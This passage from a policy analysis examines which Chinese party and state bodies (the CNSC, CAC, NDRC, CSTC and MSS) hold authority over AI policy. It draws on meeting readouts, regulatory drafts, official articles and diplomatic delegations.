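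AI is missing from that list. Goodrich found "almost no public reference" to the CSTC in connection with AI or semiconductors, but thought it was almost certainly involved in private. In at least one partial exception, Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, quotes a July 2024 interview in which Yin Hejun, the science minister, credited the new leadership arrangements with speeding up work in several fields, including AI. But this is a boast by the head of the ministry that houses the commission's office, and it doesn't identify any decision about AI.

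Those who make this case also doubt how much the CSTC can achieve. Naughton and colleagues call the reforms "no panacea" and expect bureaucratic conflicts to move elsewhere rather than end. They thought the commission would dominate the field if Xi led it, but he doesn't. Cheung answers that Xi still has the final say because the CSTC reports to him, directly or through other top bodies. MacroPolo wonders whether the many ministries, firms and laboratories will follow the commission's lead. Goodrich notes that the NDRC still appears to control major scientific infrastructure.

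MOST's capacity is another concern, because it has to serve the CSTC and run a ministry at the same time. Before the reform, though, it had 364 authorised positions, and more than 1,000 staff including its affiliated bodies. Cheung thinks this would make it far larger than other commissions' offices.

An older case described by Naughton and colleagues suggests that a commission's formal powers are a poor guide to its influence. After Western governments cut off China's access to high technology in 1989, China set up a commission for strategic weapons and space programmes. The commission was officially only advisory, but it made key decisions because the premier led it and it had direct access to the top leaders. The CSTC could also turn out stronger or weaker than its mandate, depending on who leads it and how much access it has to the top leaders.

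The CNSC is largely absent from this literature. Cheung names three bodies in charge of strategic science and technology: the CSTC, the military-civil fusion commission and the Central Military Commission's group for defence technology. All three serve national security, so in Cheung's account security concerns can drive science policy without the CNSC running it. Support for this view comes from a narrower group of researchers than the number of publications suggests, since Cheung co-wrote the 2023 paper with Naughton and most of the later work also comes from IGCC.

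### The readings side by side

| Reading | Who decides | The CNSC's role | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC primacy (an inference) | The CNSC, once AI counts as a security matter | Above the other bodies | Its rank, members and doctrine, as described by Wuthnow and Greitens |
| Working bodies govern | The CAC on rules and the NDRC on coordination, with approval from above | No stated task on AI | Sheehan |
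| Authority split on purpose | Xi, with rival leaders and agencies below him | One of Cai Qi's posts | Asia Society, and Cory on data |
| Party control of science | The CSTC on research priorities and funding, with Xi above it | Not among the main science bodies | Naughton and colleagues, MacroPolo and Cheung |

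## Where the readings part, and what the record shows

In all four readings, Xi outranks everyone else and the CAC writes most of the rules. The readings differ over whether the CNSC makes decisions about AI, whether Cai Qi's posts link the CNSC to the CAC, which body steers AI development, and how much influence the security agencies have.

### Whether the CNSC decides or signals

State media have reported at least three meetings of the CNSC:

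- In April 2014, at its first meeting, Xi introduced holistic national security.
- In April 2018, the first meeting after a party congress the previous autumn, it approved rules that made party committees at every level responsible for national security.
- In May 2023, again the first meeting after a congress, it approved the directive on public education and another on a system to monitor security risks and give early warning of them.

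State media probably publicise only the opening meeting of each term, since a body that coordinates national security presumably meets more than once every four or five years. Wuthnow's finding that local commissions meet several times a year to go over decisions from above also suggests that the central commission is more active than its publicised meetings indicate. If the pattern holds, the next readout will come in 2028, after the 2027 party congress.

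AI came up at the third meeting. A news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, quotes Xinhua's readout, which urged efforts to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The same report cites the Beijing Youth Daily on the need to assess risks and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Xi had said almost the same thing to a Politburo study session in October 2018, so that part restated existing policy. Neither of the two directives the commission approved was specifically about AI.

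The generative AI rules are a rough test of whether the meeting changed anything. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The CNSC met on 30 May, and the final rules are dated 10 July. If the commission had ordered tighter control of chatbots, the final text should be stricter than the draft, but on most points it is looser.

| Subject | April draft | July rules |
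|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
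| Prohibited output | Companies must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Companies must correct the problem, with no fixed deadline, and report it to regulators |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | None of their own, though fines under other laws still apply |

The CNSC probably did not push for a crackdown on chatbots that summer, or if it did, it lost. It may still have been involved in the change, since "improving" governance can include making rules that companies can follow, and the commission's doctrine tells officials to balance security with growth. The Politburo, which outranks the CNSC, is a likelier source. On 28 April, while the draft was open for comment, the Politburo called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence as well as to guarding against risks.

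Seven bodies signed the final rules: the CAC, the NDRC, the education ministry, MOST, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The CNSC's absence proves little, because government agencies issue rules of this type and party commissions don't sign them. The CCAC didn't sign either, although its own office wrote the text. The absence of the MSS is more informative, because it is a ministry, can sign such rules and did sign the cybersecurity review measures. The police ministry was the only security agency among the seven.

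Xi has also set out AI policy at length in other settings. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) describes a Politburo study session that April at which he called for self-reliance, mobilising resources nationwide and putting applications first. Study sessions aren't decision-making meetings, so this was also a signal, though Xi sent it through the Politburo.

There is decent evidence that the CNSC sends signals about AI policy, but no public evidence that it has made a specific decision on AI. This absence should only slightly lower confidence that the CNSC has primary authority over AI policy, because a secret decision would also leave no public evidence.

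### Whether Cai Qi joins the CNSC to the CAC

Cai Qi almost certainly directs the CNSC's office and, according to press reports and Sheehan, chairs the CCAC. He could therefore raise one commission's concerns in the other, or settle a dispute between the CAC and the MSS before it reaches Xi. Sheehan describes the CAC's connection to Cai as a "quite direct line to real power".

That is a good reason to expect some coordination, but it isn't evidence of a joint decision. The two commissions have no publicly known joint meetings, and their offices have no publicly known joint documents on AI. The CNSC's office does sometimes publish with other party bodies. In 2022, it and the Propaganda Department produced a study guide to holistic national security. But that guide was meant for a wide readership, and a joint decision about AI might not be made public.

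Xi chaired both commissions before 2023, so they were more closely joined at the top than they are now. Yet the cybersecurity review measures from that period send disputed cases to the CCAC and leave out the CNSC. If sharing a chairman didn't merge the commissions' work, sharing Cai may not either. Cai may pay closer attention to the details than Xi could, since his job is to manage the leadership's daily business, but he also has the General Office and the Central Party School to run.

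A CAC rule citing a CNSC decision, or a readout of Cai chairing a meeting of both offices, would be much better evidence of the CNSC's power as an institution. Until such evidence appears, the double role shows that Cai is powerful in AI policy. It is much weaker evidence of the CNSC's own power, because he could influence the CAC as chair of the CCAC without involving the CNSC.

### Whether the CSTC or the NDRC steers development

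The best evidence of the NDRC's role in AI policy is AI+, the State Council's plan of August 2025. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls it an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding programme and lists its six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The plan assigns the NDRC to coordinate this work, so this role is publicly documented, unlike the NDRC's reported job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries.

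The first of the six fields includes AI-assisted discovery, scientific models and automated research and development. All of this falls within the CSTC's area, but the State Council chose the NDRC as coordinator. MOST was the lead implementer of the 2017 AI plan, according to Sheehan. It became the CSTC's office between the two plans, but this promotion within the party system didn't keep it in the lead on AI. That fits poorly with the view that the party took over AI policy through the CSTC. But the two plans have different aims. The 2017 plan was largely about building up the technology, and the 2025 plan is about spreading it, which suits an economic planner better than a science ministry.

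The NDRC's role in regulation is less consistent. It signed the 2023 generative AI rules, listed directly after the CAC, but it didn't sign the March 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, which came from the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. However, a coordinator doesn't have to sign every set of rules.

The origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) give a partial view of how agencies compete for new responsibilities. The United States was due to host the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. Foreign contacts told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Several prominent Chinese AI experts then pressed the government to create one, and officials debated the idea through late summer and autumn.

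Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to own the new body. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, which formally debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association isn't formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC. The government may have chosen an association to avoid giving one agency a powerful new institute, but that is a guess.

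If what Sheehan heard is right, the NDRC gained a foothold in AI safety, well outside its usual work on planning and investment. The gain was fairly small, because it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members. Sheehan's account shows that agencies can compete over AI and leave almost no public trace, but he doesn't identify the agencies that lost, so we can't conclude that the NDRC beat MOST or the CSTC.

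Chinese agencies issue their own documents on international AI policy. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, counted three at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The NDRC published a plan for developing AI capacity around the world, MIIT published a document on ethical governance, and the CAC published an initiative on trustworthy AI agents. The newsletter saw each as an agency's claim to authority over the field. But coordinating agencies could also have published three documents on different subjects, so these are weak evidence of rivalry. Either way, the NDRC did not publish on behalf of all the agencies, and MOST published none of the three.

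The evidence is strong that the NDRC leads on the spread of AI through the economy, and moderate that it coordinates AI policy generally. The CSTC may well matter more on research, but Goodrich found almost no public sign of its work on AI. The choice between them may also matter less than it seems, because Ding Xuexiang chairs the CSTC and has the NDRC in his State Council portfolio. He could have given deployment to the NDRC and research to the CSTC without the two bodies competing for either role.

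### Whether the security side is gaining ground

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for an AI risk control system in an article published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. Caixin carried the article with a summary that relates it to the current five-year plan's reforms to modernise the national security system. Those reforms fall within the CNSC's area, so the commission could plausibly have a role in the proposed system, although the summary doesn't mention one.

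Chen's six risks cover a lot of ground:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, in a country where more than 500 million people used AI products by June 2026.
- New American models, among them Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, make it much easier to find software flaws and attack infrastructure.
- Foreign spies use AI to collect data, while Chinese users leak it by putting sensitive material into foreign products. Chen also warns about open-source agents such as "Lobster", which outsiders could hijack remotely.
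- Some countries use export controls, blacklists and closed systems to hold back others' technology.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear liability disrupt the governing of society, and the law is falling behind.
- AI is changing warfare, as in the recent conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen's six risks include algorithmic bias and legal liability, which fall outside the MSS's normal work on espionage and foreign subversion. This suggests that he is claiming a say on AI well beyond counter-intelligence. But he doesn't assign any of the risks to a Chinese agency, and the breadth of his list could simply come from the concept of holistic national security.

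The choice of magazine is not a sign that the MSS is moving into the CAC's territory. Chen had already written about AI and cyber risks for the CAC's magazine in 2023, as Liu reported in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, describes another of his articles there, which named foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber industry as the greatest external risk. The magazine also publishes other outsiders, such as Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who complained that companies build models first and add safety guardrails later (Trivium China, *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices*, 2026).

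The CAC also has its own account of the dangers, so it evidently hadn't left the subject to the MSS. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI security challenges on 1 September, twelve days before Chen's article. The Economic Daily reports that the third version of China's AI safety governance framework, a series TC260 had helped to write, also came out during that month's cybersecurity week.

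There is better evidence that the MSS has become more vocal. Greitens (2025) thinks its growing visibility reflects an apparent rise in its political influence under Xi. In 2023 the ministry warned on WeChat that AI might "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape" (Vanessa Cai, South China Morning Post). By June 2026 it was warning about "AI relay stations", services that give users access to several models through one gateway. MLex, a regulatory news service, took this as a sign that official scrutiny was spreading from AI developers to the infrastructure around them. Chen's April article in *Qiushi* listed the technology contest between great powers as one of six broad threats, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Five months later Chen wrote an article devoted to AI.

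None of this amounts to a new legal power over AI. But the ministry's role in testing for cyber vulnerabilities could grow as models get better at hacking, which would give it influence through expertise even if its formal authority stayed the same.

The security side also supports AI development. Chen's September article opens with a line from Xi's April 2025 Politburo session that puts innovation, industry and applications before regulation. In Cowhig's translation, Chen describes AI as a strategic industry and innovation as its main driving force, with security as the baseline requirement. In an earlier article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen called for greater technological self-reliance, and a security minister who fears dependence on American technology has good reasons to want Chinese AI to advance quickly.

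Foreign commentators emphasise different parts of this position. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) argues that the party worries above all about its own control of politics. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) points out that China was dismissing American calls for a slowdown while issuing these warnings. The two readings are compatible, since the party can police AI's effects on politics and still push ahead with the technology.

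Xi took a similar line at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where he said that AI must always remain under human control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua. He also urged countries to oppose the overstretching of national security in AI. This was a complaint about foreign restrictions, so it is weak evidence of how far he would let Chinese security agencies go at home.

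Diplomatic talks are another way to check which bodies matter in AI policy. Sheehan lists the Chinese participants in the first AI talks with the United States, in May 2024, in the order of China's own readout: the foreign ministry, which led, then MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party commission for diplomacy. The list did not include the CNSC or the MSS, although the American side included the National Security Council. Party status alone doesn't explain the CNSC's absence, since the foreign affairs commission took part. But diplomacy is that commission's job, and a secretive body might avoid meeting foreigners even if it had approved the Chinese position beforehand.

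In May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The agreement left open who would attend. Sheehan suggested that the NDRC would be a logical leader of the Chinese side, and that the foreign ministry's arms control department, whose head coordinates the ministry's AI affairs, was a strong alternative. The finance ministry might also have a role, because Liao Min, one of its vice-ministers, reportedly helped to set up the dialogue. These are one analyst's suggestions about a delegation, and they can't show whether the security side has gained a seat since 2024. An official list that included the MSS or the CNSC's office would be a clearer sign of change than anything in Chen's article.
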